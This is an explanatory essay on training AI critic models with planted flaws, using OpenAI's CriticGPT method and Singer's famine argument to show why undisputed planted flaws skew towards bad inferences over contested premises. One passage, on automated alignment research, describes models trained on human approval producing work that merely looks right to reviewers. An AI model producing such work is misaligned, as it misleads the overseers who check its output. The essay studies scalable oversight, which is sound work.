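# Critic Models Trained on Undisputed Planted Flaws and the Neglect of Contested Premises

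## What is a critic model, and why plant flaws to train one?

A critic model, or critic, is a language model that reads an argument and writes objections to it for a human reader. The idea arose because language models produce text faster than people can check it, and their mistakes become harder to see as the models improve. A critic that points out likely faults might make the checking easier.

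To train a critic, developers have to tell good criticism from bad, and knowing where the faults are helps. One way to know is to have a person plant a fault in a text, record where it is and what is wrong, and then grade the model's objections partly by whether they find it. OpenAI trained a critic of computer code this way in 2024. The method is harder to apply to philosophical arguments, because philosophers disagree about which ones are faulty. They do agree about some faults, but if trainers plant only those, the critic may become good at finding them and stay poor at finding anything else.

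### What can go wrong in an argument

In philosophy, an argument is a set of statements, called premises, offered in support of another statement, called the conclusion. The inference is the step from the premises to the conclusion.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument can still have false premises. For example, if all toasters are items made of gold, and all items made of gold are time-travel devices, then all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid but not sound, because a sound argument must also have true premises.

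Many reasonable arguments are not meant to be valid. In the argument "Most Greeks eat olives and Socrates is a Greek, so Socrates eats olives," the premises make the conclusion likely but do not guarantee it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* calls such an argument strong, and cogent if its premises are also true, though it notes that the terminology varies among authors.

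Moral arguments need one more adjustment, because it is not clear that a claim such as "we ought to help strangers" is true or false in the way that a claim about toasters is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, which covers the study of everyday reasoning, describes a looser test, in which a premise is acceptable to the extent that it is reasonable. A good argument then has acceptable premises and a conclusion that follows from them.

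An argument can fail in two ways. It contains an inferential error if some step neither follows from nor is supported by the premises given for it. It contains a premise defect if a premise is false, unsupported or not reasonable to accept as stated. When a critic finds either fault, the reader learns that the argument fails but not whether its conclusion is true, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

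### One argument in two versions

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries do wrong when they spend money on luxuries while others starve. He wrote in November 1971, when war, a cyclone and long poverty had left at least nine million refugees from East Bengal destitute. Version A is a light paraphrase of the core of his argument in four lines.

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
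2. By giving to famine relief, affluent people can prevent some of that suffering and death without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
3. If people can prevent something bad by some act, without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do so.
4. Therefore, affluent people ought to prevent some of that suffering and death by giving to famine relief.

Version A is valid. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that giving to famine relief meets the condition in premise 3, and premise 3 makes anything that meets that condition a duty. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise. Singer said that the conclusion had to stand, however strange it looked, unless someone rejected his principle or found a fault in his arguments for it.

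The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Singer supports with a now-famous case. A person who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a death. The principle seems almost too obvious to state, but Singer immediately adds that its uncontroversial appearance is "deceptive". It applies no matter how far away the sufferer is or how many other people could help. Anyone who followed it would live very differently from almost everyone in a rich country.

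Some people who have thought hard about the principle reject it. The philosopher John Arthur held that people are morally entitled to give greater weight to their own interests simply because those interests are their own. Singer replied in a later postscript that the notion of a moral judgment includes some element of impartiality. He also discussed a more moderate principle, which requires people to prevent very bad things only when they can do so without giving up anything morally significant. He conceded to Arthur that people could disagree with him about what counts as significant without being obviously irrational. He concluded that the moderate principle requires too little of people and kept the strong one, which is used in version A.

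Premise 3 is therefore a contested premise, one on which informed people disagree. That does not make it defective, since Singer may be right and Arthur mistaken. The argument also depends on it, because the other two premises establish only that famine is bad and that money would help, and no conclusion about what anyone ought to do follows from them alone.

Version B keeps premises 1 and 2 and the conclusion, and turns premise 3 around:

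- 3 (reversed). If people ought to prevent something bad by some act, they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.

Version B uses nearly the same words and still reads smoothly, but its conclusion no longer follows. Version A infers "they ought to prevent it" (Q) from "they can prevent it without comparable sacrifice" (P) and "if P then Q". Version B infers Q from P and "if Q then P", which is the formal fallacy of affirming the consequent.

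The gap is clear in a world where people have a duty to prevent harm only to their own children, and only when the cost to themselves is not comparable to the harm. Every premise of version B is true there: famine is bad, money would help at modest cost, and people can meet every duty to prevent harm at modest cost. Yet nobody has a duty to give to famine relief, because the reversed premise limits duties to prevent harm and doesn't create any.

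Version B is useful to a trainer because its flaw is undisputed. Singer and Arthur would both reject the argument, and neither would have to change his mind about charity to do so. The reversed premise is, if anything, easier to accept than the original, so the flaw is in the inference.

People also make mistakes like this unintentionally, and Singer discusses one in the same article. The argument is that if everyone in my position gave £5 to the relief fund, there would be enough, and there is no reason why I should give more than others in the same position, so I have no obligation to give more than £5. Singer accepts both premises and says that the argument looks sound. But the first premise is about what would happen if everyone gave, while the conclusion is about a world in which most people do not. A critic that caught mistakes like this would be useful even if it did nothing else.

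### Why a reader might want one

A useful critic given version B would explain that premise 3 states a necessary condition for a duty, while the conclusion needs a sufficient one. The reader could check this in a minute. Given version A, the critic would presumably report that the conclusion follows, and direct the reader to premise 3 and the reasons for doubting it.

Readers of philosophy have usually also relied on the author's name and the journal. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, argues that publication in a leading journal gives readers evidence about evidence, because it shows that several experts judged the reasoning worth taking seriously. A respected colleague's name is similar evidence, because it shows that someone competent chose the words. Readers have less of this evidence when a model generated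 the text and a person merely assented to it afterwards.

This has already happened. *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, the journal that printed Singer's article, has knowingly published a paper written mostly by Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. The philosopher Simon Goldstein supplied the thesis. Goldstein explains in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he also focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected errors and approved the drafts. That is a lot of human involvement, and readers of other machine-written philosophy will often have no assurance that a person was as involved.

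A critic can raise a specific objection to a specific sentence, and a reader can often judge an objection faster than she could have found it. But the critic is a language model too, so its claims carry no special authority and cannot replace the lost evidence. How much it helps depends on the quality of its objections, so researchers have begun to measure that quality. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains 951 critiques of position texts, with ratings from human experts.

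### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

The procedure for training a critic on planted faults comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI. They used models of the GPT-4 family, which newer systems have long since overtaken. Their critic, CriticGPT, reviewed code, mostly in Python.

OpenAI started from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. The method depends on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) says that ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming subtle enough for its human trainers to miss. OpenAI meant CriticGPT to help those trainers, and trained it by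 RLHF too, with one extra step at the start.

In that first step, which McAleese and colleagues call tampering, a paid contractor inserted a subtle bug into ChatGPT's answer to a coding question. In their example, a function should return several separate empty lists, and the contractor changes it to return the same list many times. The code still runs, but editing one list now changes all of them.

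Next, the contractor wrote an explanation of the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code. This explanation later defined what the planted bug was and served as an example of a good critique.

The contractor also had to make sure that the bug was hard enough to find. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three critiques it generated for the same code. If the critic spotted the bug too easily, the contractor was to introduce a trickier one. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critics and the research team. They twice gave contractors a newer critic to test against. They also trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untouched code and found that small models struggled to do it, so a critic could hardly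 succeed by picking up on superficial traces of the editing.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the tampered code: three from language models and a "gold" critique made from the contractor's own explanation. The contractor scored each critique from one to seven on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall relative to the others. Scoring nitpicks and fake problems matters because critics that catch more bugs also tend to report more spurious ones. Independent re-rating showed that contractors scored their own critiques generously, though they occasionally preferred a model's critique to the gold one.

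The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF. A reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings. The critic then wrote critiques, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the critic to make high-scoring critiques more likely.

McAleese and colleagues write that the large majority of CriticGPT's training data came from tampering with code to plant bugs, and that the rest included some unmodified answers. Dividing the total length by the average length in their table of text lengths gives roughly 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones, which suggests a smaller majority. The statement and the table may be based on different counts, but either way, planted bugs made up a large part of what CriticGPT learned from.

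### The case for planting bugs

Tampering is laborious, but McAleese and colleagues give four reasons not to rely instead on critiques of mistakes the model makes by itself. Style affects which critiques people prefer, so a well-written critique can win without being right. Contractors may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is correct. They may also fail to notice an important problem that every critique has missed. Finally, many answers have no serious fault, so critiques of them teach the critic little.

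A planted bug partly solves all four problems. The contractor knows what the fault is and can see which critiques found it, so a confident tone or an impressive technical term is much less likely to sway their judgment.

The first of two pieces of evidence for this is that contractors agreed with one another more on whether a critique had caught the reference bug than on whether it was comprehensive, nitpicked or made up a problem. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, especially on low-rated code from ordinary ChatGPT data with no reference bug. They agreed significantly more when the code had a planted bug and they had a description of it.

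I would not put the whole of that improvement down to the reference bug.

The two sets of code also differed in other ways. Planted bugs were on average more severe than natural ones, which may have made the better critique easier to recognise.

For a direct comparison, McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on critiques of unmodified code. These critics "severely under-performed", both on planted bugs and on bugs that people had found in ChatGPT's own answers. The result on ChatGPT's own bugs counts for more, since one would expect practice on planted bugs to help with planted bugs. But GPT-4 judged this comparison instead of human raters, and McAleese and colleagues give no figure for the gap and did not follow up with human evaluations. They suspect that disagreement among raters produced a worse reward model and therefore a worse critic, which is plausible.

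This is a respectable case for planting faults in code, and CriticGPT went on to find some errors that nobody had planted, including some outside code. McAleese and colleagues chose code partly because its evaluation is "crisp", meaning that people can more easily settle whether a reported problem is real. But their stated goal was a method for long, open-ended tasks that have no ground-truth measure of success, and philosophical argument is one such task.

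To apply the procedure to version B, a contractor with some training in logic would reverse the third premise of Singer's argument, record that the conclusion no longer follows, check that an existing critic sometimes misses the change, and rank the critiques. Raters would agree on which critiques had found the flaw, whether they give away half their income or nothing. They have no such agreement about version A. A contractor who shares Arthur's view could write a gold critique of premise 3, and a colleague who shares Singer's could mark the same critique as a fake problem.

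A critic trained mainly on cases like version B might therefore learn to check the inference, find nothing wrong with it, and overlook the contested premise that the argument depends on. If its trainers instead reward any objection to a premise, the critic may learn to flag every premise that anyone could dispute, in good and bad arguments alike.

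## Why are undisputed flaws mostly bad inferences, while philosophers mostly dispute premises?

Singer and Arthur disagree about how much affluent people must give, but both could see that version B fails. An inference is invalid if its premises could be true while its conclusion is false, so a critic needs to imagine only one such case. The world where people have duties only to their own children is such a case, even if neither man thinks morality is really like that.

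Objecting to a premise takes more argument. A critic of premise 3 in version A can imagine a case in which the principle demands something outrageous, but Singer can reply that the demand is correct. The critic then needs a reason to think it isn't, and that reason will be a claim about what morality requires, which is what the critic and Singer already disagree about.

Undisputed flaws should therefore tend to be bad inferences. But some undisputed flaws are in premises and some disputed ones are in inferences, and some of these exceptions matter for training a critic.

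### Which faults would judges agree on?

Nobody appears to have measured how much philosophers agree about each kind of fault, so the last column below gives rough expectations for competent judges who disagree about the conclusion.

| Planted fault | Where it lies | Expected agreement that it is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming the consequent | Inference | Very high |
| Quantifier shift | Inference | Very high |
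| Contradiction | Premises, taken together | Very high, but lower on which premise to drop |
| False empirical claim | Premise | High if judges can look it up |
| Equivocation | Inference | High in textbook cases, lower in real ones |
| Circularity | The premise gives no independent support | High for plain repetition, low otherwise |
| Weak analogy | Inference, or an unstated premise that the cases are alike | Mixed |
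| Doubtful moral principle | Premise | Low |
| Loaded intuition | Premise | Low |

A quantifier shift swaps the order of "every" and "some". Every journey has some destination, but it does not follow that there is some destination that every journey has. Readers of Aristotle have long argued about whether he makes this mistake at the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he moves from the aims of particular activities to a single highest good, but not about whether it would be a mistake. A planted flaw leaves little room even for disputes about interpretation, because the trainer wrote the faulty step and knows what it was supposed to be.

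Contradictions are an unusual case because the fault lies in the premises, but judges can still agree on it. Suppose a text claims that only conscious beings have interests, that plants are not conscious, and that plants have interests. At least one of these claims must be false, though judges may disagree about which to give up.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a stock example of equivocation, which concludes that death is happiness because each is "the end of life". "End" means the point where life stops in one premise and the purpose of life in the other, and once a reader notices this there is nothing left to discuss. The encyclopedia's example of a faulty analogy is nearly as clear: a child who gets a new toy will want to play with it, so a nation that gets new weapons will want to use them. Singer's drowning child is also an analogy, but people who reject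 his conclusion may well deny that a distant famine is relevantly like a nearby pond. Judges would probably agree that the toy analogy is flawed but disagree about Singer's.

Circularity also comes in an easy and a hard version. The easy version is repetition, as when someone argues that unlimited free speech benefits the state because the community gains when everyone can speak without limit. In the hard version, someone argues that capital punishment is wrong because it requires murdering people. If "murder" means wrongful killing, the conclusion follows, but anyone who thinks executions are justified will say that the premise assumes what the argument had to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes begging the question as an epistemic fault rather than a logical one, and notes that invalidity is not what makes either version faulty.

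This makes the charge of begging the question hard to settle. Any valid argument against a position has at least one premise that a consistent defender of the position rejects. The defender can always complain that this premise assumes the point at issue, and sometimes the complaint is fair. If a trainer planted the capital punishment argument as an example of circularity, opponents of the death penalty would be less inclined to call it circular.

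Loaded intuitions are at the bottom of the table because the two sides may disagree about little other than the judgment itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* discusses an example from the debate about free will. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the universe at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Compatibilists think people could act freely even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists think they could not.

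In the philosopher Alfred Mele's Zygote argument, a goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and knows its laws and its entire state. She creates a zygote in a woman called Mary because she has worked out that it will become a man, Ernie, who will perform a particular action thirty years later. It seems clear to many people that Ernie does not perform that action freely. But Bert is exactly like Ernie except that no goddess made him, and this difference does not seem relevant. So Bert is not free either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic universe.

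A compatibilist can reverse the argument. Bert satisfies the ordinary conditions for acting freely, there is no relevant difference between Bert and Ernie, and so Ernie acts freely too. Both arguments are valid, and both rely on the premise that there is no relevant difference, which some philosophers also deny. The encyclopedia concludes that the premise about Ernie needs more support than an appeal to intuition. A panel of compatibilists and incompatibilists would probably disagree about whether that premise is a flaw.

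Judges can also agree that a passage is faulty but disagree about what to call the fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the taxonomy of fallacies is disputed, and one grouping it gives lists affirming the consequent as a fallacy of relevance, along with personal attacks and appeals to pity. A trainer would do better to record what is wrong with the particular sentence than to rely on the name of a fallacy.

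### What a rule of unanimity does to the mix

Suppose a team wants only undisputed flaws in its training data, so it keeps a candidate only if every judge on a panel accepts it as a flaw. The invented numbers below illustrate how much this rule could change the data.

The team starts with 100 candidate flaws, of which 40 are inferential and 60 lie in premises. Three judges assess each one independently. A judge accepts an inferential flaw with probability 0.95 and a premise flaw with probability 0.5. All three accept an inferential flaw with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86, so about 34 of the 40 remain on average. All three accept a premise flaw with probability 0.5³, or 0.125, so 7.5 of the 60 remain on average. Inferential flaws therefore rise from 40% of the candidates to about 82% of the data.

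No judge in this example prefers inferential flaws or thinks that premises matter less. The change comes from multiplying unequal probabilities, and it gets larger with every judge that the team adds. It is much smaller if the team settles for a majority:

| Rule for keeping a flaw | Inferential flaws kept | Premise flaws kept | Inferential share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 40 | 60 | 40% |
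| One judge accepts it | 38 | 30 | 56% |
| Two of three accept it | 39.7 | 30 | 57% |
| All three accept it | 34.3 | 7.5 | 82% |
| All five accept it | 31.0 | 1.9 | 94% |

It is unrealistic to assume that every premise flaw has the same even chance of being accepted by a judge, because judges would react very differently to a wrong date and a doubtful moral principle. Suppose judges accept 30 of the premise flaws with probability 0.95, because they are plain errors of fact, and the other 30 with probability 0.05, because they are contested principles that only a few judges regard as defective. The average is still 0.5. If judges must be unanimous, about 26 of the plain errors survive, and the inferential share rises only to 57%.

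The expected number of surviving contested principles is still only 0.004, so the team would have to repeat the whole exercise more than 250 times to expect to keep one. The overall split between inferences and premises can look fairly balanced even when the data contain no contested premises. Anyone who audits such a dataset therefore needs to check which premise flaws it contains as well as how many.

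The other doubtful assumption is that the judges are independent. If all three agree with Arthur, they may unanimously accept that Singer's principle is a flaw, and if all three agree with Singer, they will unanimously reject that claim. Unanimity among like-minded judges is therefore weak evidence that a flaw is undisputed in the sense that matters here, which is that people accept it whatever they think of the conclusion. Agreement is strong evidence only when the panel includes people who disagree with each other, and the more they disagree, the fewer contested premises get through.

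A team can end up with the same filter without a vote. McAleese and colleagues used one contractor for each planted bug, and a philosophical version might do the same. But a contractor told to plant clear errors, who may have to explain to a manager what is wrong with the text, would probably reverse a conditional rather than try to write a subtly unreasonable moral principle.

### Faulty premises that nobody defends

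Plain factual errors are the easiest flaws to plant in a premise. If a paraphrase of Singer's article gave the number of refugees as nine thousand instead of nine million, anyone could check the figure, and neither supporters nor opponents of the argument would have reason to defend it.

Such errors also occur in real work. In a discussion of AI-assisted writing that got through quality control in academic ethics, the Prindle Institute (2026) warns that in medical ethics "ethics language can launder factual unreliability". The concern is that readers focused on the moral claims will not check the facts behind them. A critic that only checked those facts would be a useful critic of premises, and a trainer could build its data without settling any philosophical disputes.

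Some undisputed premise defects are harder to look up. One textbook example of a slippery slope is the argument that a student who skips college will have no degree, that nobody without a degree gets a good job, and that life without a good job is no fun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy locates the weakness in the premises about jobs and enjoyment, although textbooks list the argument as a fallacy, which makes it sound like a mistake of inference. Someone who accepted both premises would have no objection to the inference.

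Most judges would agree that these two claims are too strong, even if they also think the reader should go to college. Overstatements like these ("always", "only if", "nobody could") may be the most promising undisputed flaws to plant in philosophical premises, because a trainer can strengthen a reasonable claim until no competent judge would defend it. This method does not cover premises like Singer's, which many competent judges defend.

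### An inference that philosophers did dispute

Philosophers do, however, sometimes argue for years about whether a conclusion follows. The best-documented case is probably Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is widely regarded as the best argument that nobody could do otherwise if determinism were true. The argument is that if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor the events before our birth are up to us, so our acts are not up to us.

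One of van Inwagen's three formal versions uses a special operator, N. "Np" means that p is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. He gives it two rules:

- **Alpha.** If p is logically necessary, then Np.
- **Beta.** If Np, and N(if p then q), then Nq.

Beta looks reasonable. If no one has a choice about whether the sun explodes, and no one has a choice about whether life on earth ends if it does, then no one has a choice about whether life on earth ends. Let H be a complete description of the universe at some time before there were any people, L the laws of nature, and P any truth at all, such as the fact that someone raised her hand yesterday. The proof assumes determinism and takes seven steps:

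1. Necessarily, if H and L, then P. (This is what determinism means.)
2. Necessarily, if H, then if L then P. (From 1.)
3. N(if H, then if L then P). (From 2, by Alpha.)
4. NH. (Nobody has a choice about the remote past.)
5. N(if L then P). (From 3 and 4, by Beta.)
6. NL. (Nobody has a choice about the laws.)
7. NP. (From 5 and 6, by Beta.)

The argument concludes that nobody ever had a choice about anything. Its assumptions about the past and the laws of nature seem hard to dispute, so the argument depends mostly on the inference rule Beta.

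Some early critics relied on a compatibilist account of ability to argue that Beta was invalid. On a simple version of that account, a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. Nobody who tried to change the past or the laws would succeed, so the assumptions are true. But someone who tried to raise her hand might well succeed, even in a deterministic universe, so the conclusion is false. Incompatibilists were not persuaded, because they found Beta more plausible than any compatibilist account of ability. At that stage, whether a philosopher saw an inferential error in the argument depended largely on what she already thought about free will. A panel could have split over the inference much as it would split over Singer's principle.

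McKay and Johnson found a better objection in 1996. They showed that van Inwagen's rules also allow a step from Np and Nq to N(p and q). It is a logical truth that if p, then if q, then both p and q. Alpha puts an N in front of that truth, and two uses of Beta then yield N(p and q). They then described a fair coin that nobody tosses, although someone could have. Let p be "the coin does not land heads" and q be "the coin does not land tails". Both are true, because the coin never lands. Nobody had a choice about p, since tossing the coin would not have ensured heads, and likewise for q. But someone did have a choice about p and q together, because she could have ensured that the coin landed heads or tails by tossing it.

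This objection does not depend on any view about free will. Van Inwagen conceded in 2000 that Beta was invalid, and he remained an incompatibilist. Warfield, also an incompatibilist, says in a passage on the website The Information Philosopher that he would never accuse van Inwagen of incompetence but is making "the charge of fallacy". Yet he and Finch had suggested repairing the argument by requiring that the link between p and q be logically necessary. Van Inwagen instead changed the operator to mean that nobody could have done anything that *might* have made p false. Tossing the coin might have produced heads, so on this reading the coin case is no longer a counterexample.

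The matter is still not quite settled. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) argues that the coin case works only on a certain interpretation of "no choice about", and only for people who deny a principle called conditional excluded middle. The principle implies that either the coin would have landed heads if someone had tossed it, or it would not have landed heads if someone had tossed it. If it would have landed heads, then someone could have done something that would have made p false, and it is no longer obvious that she had no choice about p. If it would have landed tails, the same goes for q. The article shows that Beta is valid on Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, which accepts the principle. Philosophers also disagree about which conditions a counterexample to Beta has to meet, and Matija Bajić concludes that strong readings of those conditions hinder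 constructive debate.

The philosopher David Lewis raised a different objection to the inference, that the consequence argument equivocates between two kinds of ability. In his version, a man in a deterministic universe did not raise his hand at a meeting. If he had raised it, either the past or the laws would have been different. Lewis says that calling the man able to raise his hand ascribes to him only the ability to do something such that, *if* he had done it, the laws or the past would have been different. The argument needs him to have the ability to *cause* that difference, which would be incredible, but it establishes only the first, harmless ability.

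This charge has the same form as the one about "the end of life", but it has not ended the discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with Lewis that the argument fails to reduce compatibilism to absurdity. It also grants that incompatibilists have a point when they find it hard to believe that anyone has even the weaker ability. They can therefore say that their argument needs no equivocation. The remaining dispute is over a premise about what people are able to do.

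Basic rules of logic have critics too. Version A relies on modus ponens, the rule for inferring Q from P and "if P then Q". McGee (1985) argued in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens* that the rule can fail. His best-known case is the 1980 American presidential election. Ronald Reagan, a Republican, was well ahead in the polls, the Democrat Jimmy Carter was second, and another Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. The first premise is that if a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. The second is that a Republican will win. Modus ponens then gives the conclusion that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will, which seems wrong because Carter was far more likely to win than Anderson. McGee's cases have a second "if" inside the first, and version A doesn't, so someone convinced by McGee could still accept Singer's inference.

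Some inferences are therefore contested, and a trainer who assumed that every charge of bad inference was safe to treat as undisputed would sometimes be wrong. Judging by this debate, though, contested inferences are easier to resolve than contested premises. Van Inwagen gave up a rule he had relied on for years because of a short example about a coin, but no comparable example has persuaded either side about free will.

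### Every gap is also a missing premise

Sorting flaws into inferences and premises has a more basic problem. Any invalid argument becomes valid if someone adds the premise that if the existing premises are true, so is the conclusion. Anyone who objected to the inference then has to reject the new premise instead.

Version B is an awkward example because a generous reader can turn its undisputed inferential error into a contested premise without changing the original wording. The obvious way to repair the inference is to add Singer's original premise 3, which gives version A plus one unneeded line. Singer would accept the repaired argument, but Arthur would reject the added premise.

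Both descriptions of version B are defensible, but they answer different questions. One is whether the conclusion holds in every possible case where the stated premises are true, and Singer and Arthur give the same answer. The other is whether the missing premise is true, a moral question on which they disagree. A trainer who wants an undisputed flaw has to ask about the text as written, and a critic that silently supplies missing premises will never find one.

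Reading every text strictly as written also causes problems, because people often leave out premises, and this is usually fine. "Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal" is invalid as written, but a critic that reported it as an error would be a nuisance. Whether an inference counts as an error therefore depends partly on which missing premises a reader is willing to fill in.

Philosophers often fill in an argument's unstated premises, which may be much of the reason they seem to argue mainly about premises. In a 1924 speech, the lawyer Clarence Darrow defended a boy who, he said, "did not make himself". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns the speech into a short argument: the client is responsible for his crime only if he made himself, he did not make himself, and so he is not responsible. This is valid if "made himself" means the same thing throughout. In the ordinary sense,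 in which people make dinners and gardens, people do make something of themselves over a lifetime, so the second premise looks false. If it means making oneself from nothing, the second premise is obviously true, but the first is much harder to believe.

One could call this an equivocation. The encyclopedia instead develops a more careful version, in which people act freely only if they are the ultimate sources, or first causes, of at least some of their choices. If determinism is true, circumstances outside people's control ultimately cause everything they do, so they are not ultimate sources and never act freely. Most of the steps come from definitions or are hard to deny, and anyone who resists the conclusion now has to reject the numbered premise about ultimate sources instead of objecting to an ambiguous phrase.

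That is good philosophical practice, because it makes clear what people are disagreeing about. But the share of disputes that concern premises then partly reflects how philosophers write. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, for example, one position text presents a valid argument that is meant to get from "is" to "ought". Its validity doesn't settle the hard question, which is whether the first premise is purely descriptive or already contains a hidden "ought". The language model Claude Opus 4 called a critique that alleged a hidden "ought" "focused, devastating", and the paper lists this rating among the model's largest mistakes.

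### Does persuasive AI philosophy fail at its premises?

If models wrote philosophy that convinced careful readers but was wrong, the mistakes might mostly be in the premises, because reviewers would already have found the bad inferences. The general form of this argument comes from *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper about using AI agents to do research on AI safety.

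A task is crisp if it has clear criteria of success on which experts reliably agree, and fuzzy if it does not. Proving a mathematical result is crisp, and deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks cause trouble when human judgment of them is systematically flawed. If developers train a model on human approval of such work, the model learns to produce work that looks right to people. Review then removes the errors that people notice, so the errors that remain are disproportionately the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

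This argument is convincing, but Bowkis and colleagues say nothing about premises in particular. Their argument supports a claim about premises only if reviewers catch bad inferences more reliably than bad premises, and models don't make vastly more bad inferences to begin with.

Whether review leaves mostly premise defects depends on the mix of flaws in the drafts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers catch 90% of inferential errors and 40% of premise defects. If a model's drafts contain 50 of each, 5 inferential errors and 30 premise defects survive. If the drafts contain 90 inferential errors and 10 premise defects, 9 and 6 survive, so most of the remaining flaws are still bad inferences. Review raises the share of premise defects in both cases, from 50% to 86% in the first and from 10% to 40% in the second.

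The agreement filter also makes the assumption about what reviewers catch look safer than it is. People may agree that something is a flaw once it is pointed out, yet be unable to notice it themselves. Philosophers took years to pin down the flaw in rule Beta, although the coin example that exposes it takes a minute to explain. By contrast, readers notice immediately that Singer's principle is demanding, but half a century later they still disagree about whether it is wrong. If reviewers overlook subtle inferential errors and argue at length about conspicuous premises, selection could leave more bad inferences behind than one would expect.

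Bowkis and colleagues note that current models sometimes produce mathematical proofs that are compelling but false. The error in a false proof is usually a bad inference, since mathematicians mostly agree on their premises. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents to make mistakes that do not resemble human ones. Reviewers used to reading human work might miss strange inferences as easily as strange premises.

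Contested premises don't have to be stated as explicit claims. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whom Daily Nous quotes on why he doesn't want to receive AI-written philosophy, worries that readers absorb, without noticing, presuppositions hidden in word choices and sentence structures. For example, calling a practice "exploitation" in the first line of a text introduces a moral premise before the argument starts. A doubtful premise introduced this way could easily survive review. However, Schwitzgebel is describing a risk and has not counted cases.

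Readers' reports are mixed. One commenter on the same post had Claude finish a half-written paper and occasionally could not follow the reasoning in the result. This reader would have assumed that a human author's passage made sense and kept trying, but did not have that confidence in Claude. Another commenter reported working through difficult text and later discovering that it was nonsense from a language model. These sound more like failures of reasoning than doubtful premises. But the selection argument is about failures that readers miss, so these reports are limited evidence against it.

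No one appears to have published a breakdown of errors in AI-written philosophy that would show whether most of them are in the premises. Most existing research is on other questions. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how language models are used across academic disciplines, describes studies of whether readers can tell a model's philosophical writing from that of professionals such as Daniel Dennett. Trained experts did better than chance, though by less than the researchers had expected, and other readers found it harder. These results don't help much here, because a reader can see what is wrong with an argument without recognising its author.

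Peer review of openly AI-written papers could have supplied some data. Goldstein corrected errors in the article that Claude mostly wrote for him, and a few dozen lists of such corrections, sorted by kind, would be informative. But Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* has since decided to ban such content, so that journal is unlikely to provide them.

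The nearest available measurement comes from law. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 175 multiple-choice questions about American civil procedure, and supplied the legal rules needed to answer them. Human evaluators first marked the errors in 120 chains of reasoning. An automated evaluator built on GPT-4o then assessed all 875 chains, which contained about 4,800 steps. It found about 87% of the errors that the human evaluators had marked.

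The strongest model, GPT-4o, chose the right answer 74% of the time, but only 45% of its chains reached the right answer without any errors. About two in five of its right answers therefore came from chains with errors. The most common conclusion-level problem was a correct conclusion from false premises for GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, and a wrong conclusion from false premises for the weaker models. The most common premise-level error was misinterpreting the rules, the facts or the question.

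This supports the view that models reason well from bad premises less than it first seems to, because Mishra and colleagues count every step before the final answer as a premise. Applying a legal rule incorrectly is therefore a premise-level error in their scheme, although most philosophers would call it a bad inference. They observe that much of each chain repeats information from the question, and that most errors occur in the smaller part where the model infers something new. When a wrong conclusion follows correct premises, they assume that a premise is missing and classify the premises as incomplete, which is the same move that turns version B into version A.

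One example shows that the same flaw can be classified as a false premise or a bad inference. Marla is in Denver for a two-year training programme and has no definite plans to leave. Under the rule in the question, she is domiciled where she lives if she intends to stay there indefinitely, and having no definite plans to leave is enough. A model wrote that Marla's intent was "somewhat ambiguous" and then correctly concluded that she was domiciled in Colorado. The evaluator marked the remark as a misinterpretation and recorded a correct conclusion from a false premise. The remark is a premise for what follows, but the model inferred it from the facts about Marla's plans, so it is equally natural to call it a bad inference.

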